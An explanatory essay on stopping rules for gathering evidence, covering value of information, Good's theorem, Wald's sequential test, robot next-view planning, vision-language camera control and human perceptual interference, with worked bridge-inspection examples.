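# When an agent should gather more observations before committing to an interpretation

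## How to compute whether another observation is worth its cost

Agents often have to act on incomplete evidence. A physician may have one test result that fits two diseases, and an AI model may have a blurred photograph that fits two descriptions. Either can choose one interpretation and act on it, or first gather more evidence, which can take money or time or involve risk. The calculation is the same whether the agent is a person, a robot or a piece of software. Statisticians, decision theorists, physicians and roboticists have each worked on it, mostly in separate literatures.

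An *observation* is any new piece of evidence an agent obtains, such as a camera view, a test result or an answer to a question. An *interpretation*, or hypothesis, is one of the competing accounts of what the observations show. An agent *commits* when it stops observing and acts or answers based on one interpretation. A conclusion is *underdetermined* when the available evidence fits at least two interpretations that call for different answers. Committing before the evidence is sufficient is *premature commitment*, which physicians call premature closure. The opposite mistake is to keep gathering observations that can no longer change the agent's action or answer. A *stopping rule* is a rule for deciding, from the evidence so far, whether to observe again or commit.

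### A dark mark on a bridge

Suppose a drone inspecting a bridge finds a dark mark that is either a crack or a stain. Based on experience with similar marks, the probability of a crack is 0.3. This is the *prior*, the probability of an interpretation before a given observation. Closing the bridge costs 20 units either way. Leaving it open costs nothing if the mark is a stain and 100 units if it is a crack. The drone can also take a close photograph, which its software labels positive or negative for a crack. The software labels 90% of cracks and 20% of stains positive.

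Without the photograph, closing the bridge costs 20 and leaving it open costs 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average, so the agent should close it. Closing remains the better choice as long as the probability of a crack is above 0.2, where the two expected costs are equal. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first presented in 1991) gives the general formula for this threshold as p* = C / (C + B), where C is the cost of acting unnecessarily (20 here) and B is the benefit of acting when necessary (80 here, the 100 avoided minus the 20 spent).

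Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*, the probability after the observation. For example, of 100 such marks, 30 are cracks and 70 are stains. The photograph is positive for 27 of the cracks and 14 of the stains, so the probability of a crack after a positive is 27/(27 + 14), or 0.66. It is negative for the other 3 cracks and 56 stains, so the probability of a crack after a negative is 3/(3 + 56), or 0.05.

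The same calculation is shorter in odds. The prior odds of a crack are 30 to 70, or 0.43. A positive result multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of that result given a crack divided by its probability given a stain, which is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. A negative result multiplies them by 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. If the errors in successive photographs are independent, each new photograph multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio. A negative is stronger evidence than a positive because it divides the odds by 8, while a positive multiplies them by 4.5.

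### What the photograph is worth

The *value of information* is how much an observation is expected to improve the agent's decision, before subtracting the observation's cost. For the bridge, it can be calculated from a small table. Each entry is the probability of a result multiplied by the average loss from the action taken after that result.

| Result of the photograph | Close the bridge | Leave it open |
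|---|---|---|
| Positive (probability 0.41) | 8.2 | 27 |
| Negative (probability 0.59) | 11.8 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 30 |

An agent that acts now must pick a single column, and closure has the lowest total, an expected loss of 20. If it looks first, it can pick a column for each row, closing the bridge after a positive (8.2) and leaving it open after a negative (3), for an expected loss of 11.2. The photograph is therefore worth 20 − 11.2 = 8.8. If the flight costs 3, the net gain is 5.8 and the drone should fly. If the flight costs 10, the agent should close the bridge without looking.

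If an observation settled the question for certain, the agent would close the bridge only if it had a crack, at an expected cost of 0.3 × 20 = 6. That is 14 less than the expected cost without the observation. No test of this mark can therefore be worth more than 14, and an agent can reject any test that costs more without considering its accuracy.

All of the 8.8 comes from the negatives, because a positive makes the agent surer of a crack but doesn't change its decision to close the bridge. If closing cost 4 instead of 20, the threshold would fall to 0.04 and the agent would close the bridge even after a negative. The photograph would then be worth nothing, though it would be just as informative about the mark. A stopping rule based only on the agent's uncertainty, such as looking until it is 95% sure, can therefore make it stop too early or too late, because the rule leaves out what a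 mistake costs and whether the remaining doubt could change the action.

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the calculation in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard developed it further in 1966. In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues credit both works for the quantity that their language-model agents estimate before asking a user a question.

### Where looking one step ahead fails

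Suppose the drone takes the photograph and it shows no crack. The probability of a crack is now 0.05, and leaving the bridge open has an expected loss of 5.1. Should the drone take another photograph?

If the second photograph is also negative, the probability drops below 0.01. If it is positive, the probability rises back to 0.194, just under the threshold of 0.2. The bridge stays open either way, so one more photograph is worth nothing. An agent that considers only the next observation stops here, even if the photograph is nearly free.

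If the agent takes two more photographs and both come out positive, the probability of a crack rises to 0.52. The agent then closes the bridge at a cost of 20 instead of accepting an expected loss of 52, which saves 32. The probability of two positives is 0.079, so the pair is worth 0.079 × 32, or about 2.5. The agent takes the second photograph only if the first is positive, which happens about 24% of the time, so the plan uses 1.24 photographs on average. At a price of 1 each, the plan has a net gain of about 1.3, which an agent that looks only one step ahead forgoes.

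One-step lookahead, which decision theorists call *myopic*, can stop too early when observations don't have diminishing returns. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that this can happen even in very simple models, because it can take several observations to "convince" an agent to change its action. *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) contains a similar case with noisy measurements. One item has a known value and the other an uncertain one. A single measurement of the uncertain item costs more than it is worth, so the myopic algorithm takes none, even though several in a row would be worth their cost. The value gained per measurement rises up to the third. For the same reason, Frazier and Powell show in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information* that an agent with many similar options and a small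 budget often does better to ignore some of them completely than to spread its measurements evenly and learn too little about any of them.

The agent can solve the problem exactly by working backwards. It sets a maximum number of photographs and finds the action with the lower average loss for every state the evidence could be in after the last one. Then it steps back one photograph at a time, and at each state compares the loss from acting at once with the cost of another photograph plus the average loss from continuing. This takes little computation when the photographs are identical, because only the number of positives and negatives matters, so ten photographs can lead to only eleven different states. With tests of different kinds, the number of possible sequences grows exponentially, as it does when a robot plans a whole route of camera views.

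Heckerman and colleagues offer a shortcut for that case. Their program first checks each test alone. If no single test is worth its cost, it ranks the tests by net value, then computes the value of the top two together, the top three, and so on. If any of these groups is worth its cost, the agent performs the top-ranked test and starts the calculation again. They also cite evidence that the myopic rule does less harm in practice than the bridge example might suggest. In a 1968 study of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease, G. A. Gorry found that one-step lookahead did not noticeably reduce diagnostic accuracy. The trap occurs only if the agent is so far to one side of its threshold that no single result can carry it across, but one strong piece of evidence for the wrong interpretation is enough to put it there.

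### When free information can hurt

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent which can make an observation at no cost never lowers its expected utility by making it before acting. (Utility is the value of an outcome to the agent; here it is the loss with its sign reversed.) The proof is visible in the bridge table. Acting now means choosing one column for both rows, and looking first means choosing a column row by row. Anyone choosing row by row can always pick the same column twice, so the freedom to choose cannot make the total worse. In symbols, with f(j, k) for the expected utility contributed by act j after result k:

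Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The two sides are equal only when the same act is best after every possible result, which is why the second photograph of the bridge was worth nothing.

Others proved versions of this result before Good. Ramsey (1990) proves one in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note written in the 1920s but not published at the time. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and lists Leonard Savage's 1954 proof and Raiffa and Schlaifer's treatment as later forerunners of Good's.

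The theorem concerns averages, so a true observation can still leave an agent worse off in a particular case. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) gives the example of someone who correctly learns that the weather is either sunny or windy, goes out hoping for sun, and finds it windy. In the bridge example, this happens 3% of the time, when the mark is a crack but the photograph comes out negative. An agent that would have closed the bridge without looking then leaves it open and loses 100. The gains in the other cases outweigh this loss.

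In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms lists the proof's assumptions. Observation must be free, and it must not alter what is observed. Skyrms illustrates the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is. The agent must also be certain that it will update its probabilities by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act by its new probabilities. Pettigrew adds that whatever the agent learns must be true, and that the things it might learn must divide up the possibilities without overlap.

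In practice, the theorem's conditions probably fail most often because the agent's model is wrong. The "expected utility" in the theorem is calculated from the agent's own beliefs about the instrument. Suppose the agent believes that the camera catches 90% of cracks, but it actually catches 50%. The agent closes the bridge after a positive and opens it after a negative. Its true average loss is then 20.8, slightly worse than the loss of 20 from closing the bridge without flying the drone. With these losses, following the photograph is better than simply closing the bridge only if the true detection rate is above about 53%. An agent that knew the true rate would avoid the extra loss. It would put the probability of a crack at 0.21 after a negative, keep the bridge closed, and conclude that the photograph was worthless.

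Misreading the evidence does a different kind of damage. In an example from Pettigrew, four equally likely states are numbered 1 to 4 around a ring, and the evidence narrows the possibilities to the true state and its two neighbours. In state 1 the agent learns "4, 1 or 2". Two of those three are even, so it accepts a bet that wins 4 if the state is even and loses 6 if it is odd, and it loses. The same thing happens in all four states, so free, true evidence makes the agent lose 6 every time. The agent learns "4, 1 or 2" only when the state is 1, so it would have known the state if it had considered how its evidence was produced. A more ordinary version of the mistake is to count one photograph twice, once as an image and once as an entry in the inspection log, which would raise the probability of a crack from 0.66 to 0.90 with no new evidence.

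An adversary can exploit either weakness. For example, a contractor who wants the bridge open could take ten photographs and forward one that shows no crack, if there is one. When a crack exists, at least one of the ten photographs will miss it about 65% of the time, so the forwarded photograph should leave the probability of a crack at 0.22, and the bridge should stay closed. An agent that treats it as an ordinary photograph computes 0.05 and opens the bridge.

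An adversary can also tamper with the stakes rather than the evidence. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes two boxes filled by a reliable predictor. If the predictor expected you to look out of the window before choosing a box, the black box holds $1 and the white box nothing. If not, the white box holds $2 and the black box nothing. You think each equally likely. Without looking, you take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you look, you become confident that the predictor foresaw it, so you switch to the black box, which is worth 50 cents by your present estimate. Under causal decision theory, looking now cannot change what is already in the boxes, so the free information halves your expected payoff.

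Philosophers disagree about when the theorem holds. It fails in evidential decision theory, where an act counts as better if it is a sign of good outcomes, whether or not it causes them. According to *Can free evidence be bad*, it also fails for agents whose probabilities are ranges instead of single numbers. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, think the theorem may simply be false, and would replace "look before you leap" with the advice to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. For inspecting bridges, the two pieces of advice are nearly the same, and using the wrong model is a much greater concern than the predictor.

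### Wald's sequential test

The calculations so far need a prior and a utility for every outcome. Often an agent has neither, and wants only to keep its error rate below some level with as few observations as possible. Wald (1945) gave the standard procedure for this, the *sequential probability ratio test*, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The agent decides after each observation whether to take another, instead of fixing the number in advance as was done before.

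It uses the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that evidence adds instead of multiplying. The running total starts at zero. Each positive photograph adds ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.50, and each negative one subtracts 2.08. The agent chooses the two error rates it will tolerate: α, the chance of calling a stain a crack, and β, the chance of calling a crack a stain. These set an upper threshold of ln((1 − β)/α) and a lower one of ln(β/(1 − α)). With both rates at 5%, the thresholds are plus and minus 2.94. The agent declares a crack if the total reaches the upper threshold, declares a stain if it reaches the lower one, and otherwise takes another photograph.

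| Photographs so far | Running total | Wald's test | Probability of a crack (prior 0.3) | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Observe again | 0.30 | Close |
| Positive | 1.50 | Observe again | 0.66 | Close |
| Negative | −2.08 | Observe again | 0.05 | Leave open |
| Negative, positive | −0.58 | Observe again | 0.19 | Leave open |
| Negative, positive, positive | 0.93 | Observe again | 0.52 | Close |
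| Two positives | 3.01 | Crack | 0.90 | Close |
| Two negatives | −4.16 | Stain | 0.01 | Leave open |

The test never reaches a verdict after one photograph, but it stops after two if they agree. By exact calculation for this camera, it uses slightly under three photographs on average, whether the mark is a crack or a stain. It calls a stain a crack about 4.4% of the time and misses about 1.6% of cracks. A test with a fixed number of photographs would need six to keep both error rates under 5%, since four would miss 5.2% of cracks. *Sequential probability ratio test*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, reports a similar saving from general experience, of 50% or more in many cases.

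Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test of the same two hypotheses needs fewer observations on average, whether the mark is a crack or a stain, if both its error rates are at least as low. Such a test can't be quicker with cracks even if it is slower with stains. The guarantee covers only the average, so a particular run can still be long. When the mark is a crack, nearly one run in five needs more than four photographs.

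Wald's formulas for the thresholds are approximations. They would be exact if the running total always landed right on a threshold, but it usually overshoots, as it does here by reaching 3.01 when the threshold is 2.94. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that with these thresholds the test doesn't guarantee the requested error rates or the smallest sample, although common software uses them. In the bridge case, each true error rate could be at most 5.3% instead of the requested 5%, and the two can't add up to more than 10%. Thresholds of ln(1/α) and ln β, or plus and minus 3.00, guarantee that each rate stays under 5%, and two positives still cross the upper one.

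A more important limit is that the optimality theorem assumes two fixed hypotheses and independent observations. If the mark is actually rust, and rust tests positive 58% of the time, the positives and negatives move the running total almost equally in both directions. The test then takes more than four photographs on average and still ends in a verdict of crack or stain, because those are the only two options. Independence can fail too. Two photographs of the same spot in the same light may share a shadow that looks like a crack, so the total can reach 3.01 and the agent commits on what is really one observation. Wald's test still works for dependent observations if the agent knows how they depend on one another and computes the likelihood ratio accordingly, but this is harder, and the simple formulas for the test's average length no longer hold.

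The 5% is the error rate among stains and also among cracks, not the probability that a given verdict is wrong. If only 1% of such marks were cracks, two positives would still give the verdict "crack", but the probability of a crack would be only 17%. An agent that has a prior and a table of costs should use them. With the figures from the bridge example, it might well close the bridge without taking any photographs, while Wald's test would require two.

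### Doubt that no observation can remove

Both methods assume that there is something useful left to observe. A conclusion can be underdetermined because the agent has not yet made an observation that it could make, as with the mark before the drone flies closer, or because no observation it could make would help distinguish the interpretations. For example, if a coat of paint makes the camera equally likely to return a positive for a crack and for a stain, the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so more photographs will not change the running total.

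More observations can have limited value when the answer does not exist yet. Shaiderman and Solan (2026), in *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making*, study an observer who must predict where a moving target, such as a submarine, will be on a given day. On each earlier day the observer may check one location and learn only whether the target is there. In one of their examples, the target moves around a ring of four positions, each time going at random to one of the two neighbouring positions. Even after a sighting reveals the target's current position, the best forecast of its next position is right only half the time. More days of watching bring the chance of a correct forecast closer to one half but never above it. If the target's position were drawn independently each day, earlier sightings would not improve the forecast at all.

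Waiting can even make a correct call less likely. In another of their examples, the chance of a correct call is 2/3 if the observer has to make it on the first day, and it falls with each extra day of watching, because the target becomes harder to predict faster than the new sightings can make up for. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the extra observations delay the call. But agents can easily forget to account for the delay.

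For a stopping rule, the important distinction is between uncertainty that the agent's available observations can reduce and uncertainty that they can't. This differs from the usual statistical distinction between *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance. Uncertainty about whether the paint hides a crack is epistemic, but a drone with only a camera can't resolve it, while an engineer with an ultrasonic probe could do so in minutes. An agent can check which case it is in by comparing the value of certainty (14 for the bridge) with the value of the available observations, singly and in sequence. If certainty is worth a great deal but no available observation or sequence is worth its cost, looking longer will not help. Checking only the next observation is not enough, as the photograph after a first negative shows.

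One response is *abstention*, declining to answer because the evidence does not settle the question. If the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and 3 for abstaining, the agent should answer only when its favoured interpretation has a probability of at least 0.7. The penalty for abstaining needs to be realistic, because at 0 the agent would answer only when certain, and at 10 it would always guess.

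The bridge must stay either open or closed while the experts disagree, so the agent cannot abstain, but it can hedge by choosing an action that does tolerably well under both interpretations. Suppose a weight limit carries a loss of 5 if the mark is a stain and 40 if it is a crack. At the prior of 0.3, its expected loss is 15.5, which is better than closing the bridge (20) or leaving it fully open (30). It remains the best choice for any probability of a crack between about 0.08 and 0.43. With a weight limit available, the original photograph is worth 4.3 instead of 8.8, so a flight that costs 5 is no longer worthwhile.

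## A robot that chooses its next view

The drone in the bridge example could take only one kind of photograph, so its only choice was whether to take another. A robot with a movable camera also has to choose where to look from, because it may be able to answer a question about an object from one side but not from another. *Active perception* means choosing where, how and when to sense according to what the agent needs to find out.

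### Perception as a search

In *Active Perception*, Bajcsy (1988) objected that most research on machine perception analysed images that a passive sensor had collected. People's pupils adjust to the light, their eyes focus and converge, and they move their heads or put on glasses to see better. "We do not just see, we look," Bajcsy wrote, but found no adequate theory or example of this in machine perception.

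Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos (2017), in *Revisiting active perception*, trace the idea back to Shakey, a mobile robot developed from 1966 to 1972 that could plan how to use its cameras, range-finders and bumpers. In 1970 Tenenbaum, a member of the Shakey team, described a vision system in which the computer adjusted the camera as part of recognising what was in view. A year later Barrow and Popplestone suggested that a vision program could resolve ambiguities by moving round an object or prodding it, but they offered no method.

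Under the 2017 definition, an active perceiver knows *why* it wants to sense, then chooses *what* to perceive and works out *how*, *when* and *where* to do it. Suppose a robot making a salad needs a knife. That need is the why. The what is the part of the table where a knife is likely to lie, and the where is a viewpoint from which no bowl hides it. The how covers pointing and focusing the camera, and the when covers how long the robot's expectation stays valid. An active perceiver must have the why and at least one of the others. A security camera that sweeps a car park on a fixed timetable isn't an active perceiver, because nothing it needs to know affects where it points. The definition doesn't include a rule for stopping, but it follows from the why that the robot has no reason to keep sensing once nothing it could see would change what it does next.

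Much of the early work gave the robot a fixed goal for choosing views. In *next-best-view planning*, which dates from the 1980s, a robot building a three-dimensional model generates candidate viewpoints and moves to the one that should reveal the most unseen surface. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *I-Perceive* that such methods mainly optimise coverage and can't interpret what a user wants to know. Coverage is also a poor guide for identifying an object, since a large unseen surface may look the same whichever interpretation is correct.

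### A robot looking for a bottle

In *Nonmyopic View Planning for Active Object Detection*, Atanasov, Sankaran and colleagues (2013) worked out the whole decision for a robot with a depth camera, which measures the distance to each visible point. The robot must determine whether an object on a cluttered table is a particular bottle and, if so, which way it faces.

The robot chooses among seven interpretations. Either the object is not the bottle, or it is the bottle turned in one of six directions, 60 degrees apart. The robot's *belief* is a list of seven probabilities, one for each interpretation, that add up to 1. Its camera can occupy any of 42 viewpoints on the upper half of a sphere around the object. At each step the robot can move to another viewpoint and look, stay where it is and look again, or declare one of the interpretations.

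A recognition program compares each depth image with stored views of the known objects and reports the closest match. The planner uses this report, which may be wrong, as its observation. To measure how often the program errs, Atanasov and colleagues ran it in simulation from 128 positions around each object, 20 times from each position and for every pattern of occlusion, and counted the reports. The counts give the *observation model*, the probability of each report from each viewpoint under each interpretation. After a report z from viewpoint v, the planner updates the belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each interpretation h by P(z | v, h) and rescaling the results to sum to 1. As in the bridge example, it treats successive views as independent, even two from the same place.

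Any wrong declaration costs 75, whether the robot has the object wrong or only its direction. Each view costs 1, plus the distance the camera travels along a sphere of radius 1, so a view from a quarter of the way round costs 2.57. The lowest expected cost J from viewpoint x with belief p is

J(x, p) = min { L(p), minᵥ [ g(x, v) + E J(v, p′) ] }

L(p) is the expected loss from declaring the most likely interpretation now, which is 75 times the probability that this interpretation is wrong. The other term is the cost g of the best next view plus the average of J over the beliefs p′ that the view could lead to. The robot stops when L(p) is smaller.

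If a wrong answer carries a loss of 75, a robot that is 70% sure faces an expected loss of 22.5. A view with a cost of 2.57 is worth taking if it should raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 3.4 percentage points, or if it leads to later views that will. Above 98.7% the robot always stops, because its expected loss is then less than 1, the lowest cost of any view. Below that, there is no fixed confidence threshold for stopping. For example, a robot that is 70% sure should stop if none of its viewpoints can help it distinguish between the remaining interpretations.

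Problems like this are *partially observable Markov decision processes*, or POMDPs. A POMDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the probability of each observation, and the cost of each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives observations rather than the state itself, so it acts on its belief, which sums up everything it has seen. In the bottle problem, the state consists of the camera's position, which the robot knows, and the object's identity and orientation, which it doesn't. There are 49 actions, one for each viewpoint and one for each declaration.

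Exact solutions are rarely practical, because the space of possible beliefs grows exponentially with the number of interpretations. Atanasov and colleagues used an algorithm that samples beliefs the robot could reach and computes approximate costs for those. The algorithm runs before the robot starts, so the robot only has to look up what to do.

### Reducing uncertainty or improving the decision

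A common shortcut is to pick the view with the largest expected reduction in *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the belief is. Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, in bits, and is zero when one interpretation is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The expected reduction is the *mutual information* between the observation and the true interpretation.

Suppose the robot has to say only whether an object is a bottle or a jug, and the penalty for a mistake is 75. It is 80% sure the object is a bottle, and the handle is equally likely to point left or right. From above, the robot could see which way the handle points, but bottles and jugs look the same. From the side, it could tell a bottle from a jug but couldn't see which way the handle points. The penalty for taking either view is the same.

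| View | Entropy left | Expected loss from declaring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 bits | 15 |
| From above | 0.72 bits | 15 |
| From the side | 1.00 bits | 0 |

The view from above removes more uncertainty and is worth nothing, while the side view is worth 15.

Computing entropy only over what matters to the task fixes the problem here, but the two criteria can disagree even when every interpretation matters and all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose the object is one of five, with probabilities 0.30, 0.25, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, and the robot may take one more view before naming it. One view shows whether the object is among the two most likely. It removes 0.99 bits of entropy on average, and the robot then names the right object 45% of the time. Another view shows only whether the object is the second most likely. It removes 0.81 bits on average, but the robot is then right 55% of the time,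 because this view separates the two leading candidates. Entropy is a better guide when many more views will follow, since narrowing the field can help later even if it doesn't improve the next decision.

Atanasov and colleagues compared their planner with three simpler policies on 70 simulated tables, starting the camera from 50 positions at each. The first policy took a single view. The second moved to random nearby viewpoints. The third chose the unvisited viewpoint with the most mutual information per unit of cost, which they call the most widely used approach. The second and third policies stopped when the probability of one interpretation passed 60%.

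| Policy | Correct, bottle present | Correct, no bottle | Views, bottle present | Views, no bottle | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single view | 54% | 90% | 1 | 1 | 31.5 |
| Random views | 70% | 92% | 2.4 | 5.0 | 24.8 |
| Most information per cost | 79% | 95% | 2.4 | 5.3 | 19.3 |
| Nonmyopic planner | 83% | 93% | 2.4 | 2.1 | 15.9 |

When the bottle was present, the last three policies took the same number of views on average, so the planner's better results did not come from looking more often. When the bottle was absent, the information-seeking policy kept looking for more than twice as long. The extra views reduced the penalty for mistakes by about 1.1 but added 7.1 for looking and moving.

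However, the comparison does not cleanly test entropy against decision value, because the planner differs from the information-seeking policy in three ways. It minimises expected cost, looks several steps ahead, and works out when to stop instead of using a threshold. The threshold was crude, since the expected loss at 60% certainty is still 30, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

On a real PR2 robot with a depth camera on its wrist, the planner was correct about 76% of the time when the bottle was present and 98% of the time when it was not. Most of the mistakes were missed bottles. The planner also needed more views and more movement than in simulation, which Atanasov and colleagues attribute to an observation model that came from a simulated sensor. If missing a bottle is worse than a false alarm, a higher penalty for misses would make the planner look longer before ruling a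 bottle out.

### Robots that take questions in words

The bottle planner needs a model of every object and a full list of interpretations. A *vision-language model*, an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text, needs neither, so a user can just ask it whether a mug is empty. But it has no explicit belief or table of penalties, so its designers need other ways to train it to look and to make it stop looking.

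Several systems from 2025 and 2026 learn only where to look. *Look, Zoom, Understand* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2025) controls a camera that can pan, tilt and zoom from a fixed position. *Toward Ambulatory Vision* (Koo, Choi and colleagues, 2025) lets a robot turn, drive forward and turn its camera once. Huang and colleagues' model takes a few images and an instruction such as "Prepare to open the oven" and outputs a complete camera position and direction. In *Look Before You Act* (2026), a robot arm follows a planned path of 30 camera positions once per task, before it starts to handle objects.

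Two other systems can also stop looking. In *Rendering-Free Lookahead for Question-Guided Active Vision* (Sakamoto, Azuma and colleagues, 2026), a camera chooses between ten small motions and a stop action. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (Liu and Yang, 2026), a robot arm chooses at each step whether to take another view, ask the user a question or make a final selection.

| System | Training | Test result | Decides when to stop? |
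|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 50,000 automatically labelled images, then 450 real examples | Target clear and centred in 96% of trials in 50 real scenes | No, one adjustment |
| Koo and colleagues | 1,867 pairs of simulated views | 83.7% of questions answered correctly, against 72.1% when GPT-5 chose the move | No, one move |
| Huang and colleagues | 232,000 instructions paired with views, then 96,000 refined ones | No missed targets or collisions in 52 simulated tasks, against 27% for GPT-5.4 | No |
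| Sakamoto and colleagues | 132,000 scored camera motions | Answers rated 3.05 out of 5, against 2.81 for GPT-5.1 | Yes, but without training for it |
| Liu and Yang | None, a prompted commercial model | Right object in 9 of 9 scenarios | Yes |

The systems differ considerably in what their training rewards. Yang and colleagues reward camera movements that come close to a human operator's, and Huang and colleagues train their model to reproduce target views. Koo and colleagues start in a similar way but then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries moves and receives a reward if a second model answers the question correctly from the new view. This reward is close to decision value, except that it includes no penalty for moving.

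A robot that has to move can also end up worse off. In Koo and colleagues' test on real indoor scenes, answers from the starting view scored 58.7 out of 100. When the untrained model chose a move, the score fell to 55.0. After training it rose to 70.7, and the best view would have given 78.1. An option to stay put would have protected the untrained model, but staying was never the right choice in this test, because Koo and colleagues built the starting views so that the object in question was out of sight.

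Huang and colleagues also ran their model repeatedly, adding each new image to its input. The views improved step by step until they were nearly as good as when the model had the extra images from the start. The model proposes a new view each time, however good the current one is, so something else has to end the loop.

Sakamoto and colleagues come closest to estimating whether a view is good enough. They ask a vision-language model whether it can answer the question from a view, and take its raw scores for "yes" and "no", Y and N. The view's *answerability* is e^Y / (e^Y + e^N), a number between 0 and 1. During training, a computer draws the view that each possible motion would produce in a digital copy of a real room, and the model scores it. For the three best motions, the computer also tries every useful second motion and keeps the best score. A copy of the model then learns to predict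 these scores from the question, the recent images and a description of the motion, so the robot doesn't need a digital copy of the room it is working in.

On 377 test questions in unfamiliar rooms, a judging model gave the trained system's answers an average of 3.05 out of 5. The same underlying model scored 2.14 when it picked motions directly and 2.47 when it learned to copy the motions chosen in training. Looking one motion ahead instead of two gave 2.98, so most of the gain came from judging single views well. The system switches off the new training when deciding whether to stop, so it stops the same way as the untrained version. The improvement therefore comes from better views, not a better stopping rule. Answerability doesn't account for the effort of another motion or the harm a wrong answer could do.

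The same is true of most stopping rules in *embodied question answering*, where a robot explores a building to answer a question about it. According to *EmbodiedBrain* (2026), the GraphEQA system uses a vision-language model's confidence in its answer to judge whether it needs more evidence. Another system, Explore-EQA, uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates the model's confidence on past examples, and stops when only one answer remains plausible. *FAST-EQA* (2026) asks GPT-4o whether the most relevant images are enough to answer the question. Calibration makes the model's confidence more trustworthy, but a robot that stops at a given level of confidence requires the same confidence when looking for a lost sock as when looking for a gas leak.

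Liu and Yang's robot shows that an agent can take more views than it needs when its method doesn't penalize them. They tested nine tabletop scenarios once with each of four methods. The robot that could move its camera found the right object every time. Choosing from the first view alone was right in two scenarios, and two methods that could question the user but not move the camera were right in seven. Those two failed when the requested box was outside the first view, because they asked only about objects already in sight. But to tell two volumes of the same book apart, the robot that could move its camera took 16 new views, while the two questioning methods needed one question. In another scenario, the choice from the first view was already correct, but the robot took two more views. Nine single runs are too few to say how often this happens.

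A robot can correctly answer questions about a scene without having looked at it. In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave a small vision-language model 200 navigation tasks in simulated houses, followed by 800 multiple-choice questions about things along a reference route. The model never reached its target. It travelled about a metre on average, and 172 of the runs ended because it was stuck. This failure was partly due to the test, which ended a run after eight steps without a change of position, even if the robot was turning to look around. The model still answered 45.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.4% when it was given no images and 33% for guessing.

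When Garg and colleagues moved the camera along the reference route and gave the model the relevant images, its score rose to 57.4%, so the route did contain useful evidence. But that score overstates how much the model learned from what the images showed. On questions about how many rooms the route passed through, the model scored 68%, and counting the images it received would have scored 59.5%.

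## Blurred pictures that slowly come into focus

A poor first view slows the bottle-finding robot but doesn't make later views less useful, because the robot weighs each report by how reliable it is from that angle. People seem to be worse at this. In 1964 the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter found that people who first saw a picture badly out of focus were less likely to recognise it later than people who first saw it when it was less blurred. This effect is called *perceptual interference*.

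### The 1964 experiment

Bruner and Potter projected eight colour slides of ordinary things onto a screen. *Perception*, a chapter of Richards Heuer's 1999 book for CIA analysts, mentions a dog on grass, a fire hydrant and a motorway junction seen from the air. Each slide started at one of three levels of blur and sharpened over 13, 35 or 122 seconds. It stopped at the same point short of full focus for every viewer, who then reported what they saw.

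*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) describes an experiment in which about 90 people watched blurred pictures slowly come into focus. Fewer than a quarter of those who began with severe blur eventually identified the pictures, compared with more than half of those who began with light blur.

The effect of viewing time is less clear. *Perception* reports that longer exposure to the blur made recognition harder, while Snodgrass's *Facilitation and Interference in Identification of Pictures and Words* (1993) credits Bruner and Potter with finding that it helped. Both effects may exist, since Snodgrass and a student, Chun Luo, later found in experiments with fragmented pictures that interference increased with more time on the poor early views and decreased with more time on the final view.

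Bernstein, Loftus and Meltzoff (2005) describe in *Object identification in preschool children and adults* how Bruner and Potter also ran the sequence backwards. Some viewers watched pictures go from extreme to moderate blur, and others watched the reverse. Those who watched the pictures sharpen did far worse, although the range of blur was the same.

An agent that followed Bayes' rule would do equally well in either direction. A blurred picture contains no information that a sharper version lacks. Once the agent has seen the sharper version, the blurred one has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't affect its conclusion, regardless of when the agent saw it. The early views were free and accurate, but they still made the viewers less likely to be right. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which covers only agents that update correctly.

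In Snodgrass's everyday example, someone who may be a friend is walking towards you from several blocks away. The experiments suggest that it is better to look away and then look carefully over the last hundred feet, though most people would probably study the face the whole time.

### Are wrong guesses hard to give up?

Bruner and Potter attributed the interference partly to "the difficulty of rejecting incorrect hypotheses based on substandard cues". In another 1964 study, by Davison, viewers mistook a black puppy and its shadow for a bull, a hog or a grand piano. If Bruner and Potter are right, a viewer who has settled on a bull interprets each slightly clearer view as a bull, and gives up that interpretation only when the picture obviously contradicts it.

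Rabin and Schrag point out that a first impression can persist for two reasons. The viewer may stop paying attention once an interpretation seems good enough, which can be reasonable if attention takes effort, though it risks committing too early. Or the viewer may keep looking but misread contrary evidence as support, which more looking doesn't reliably correct.

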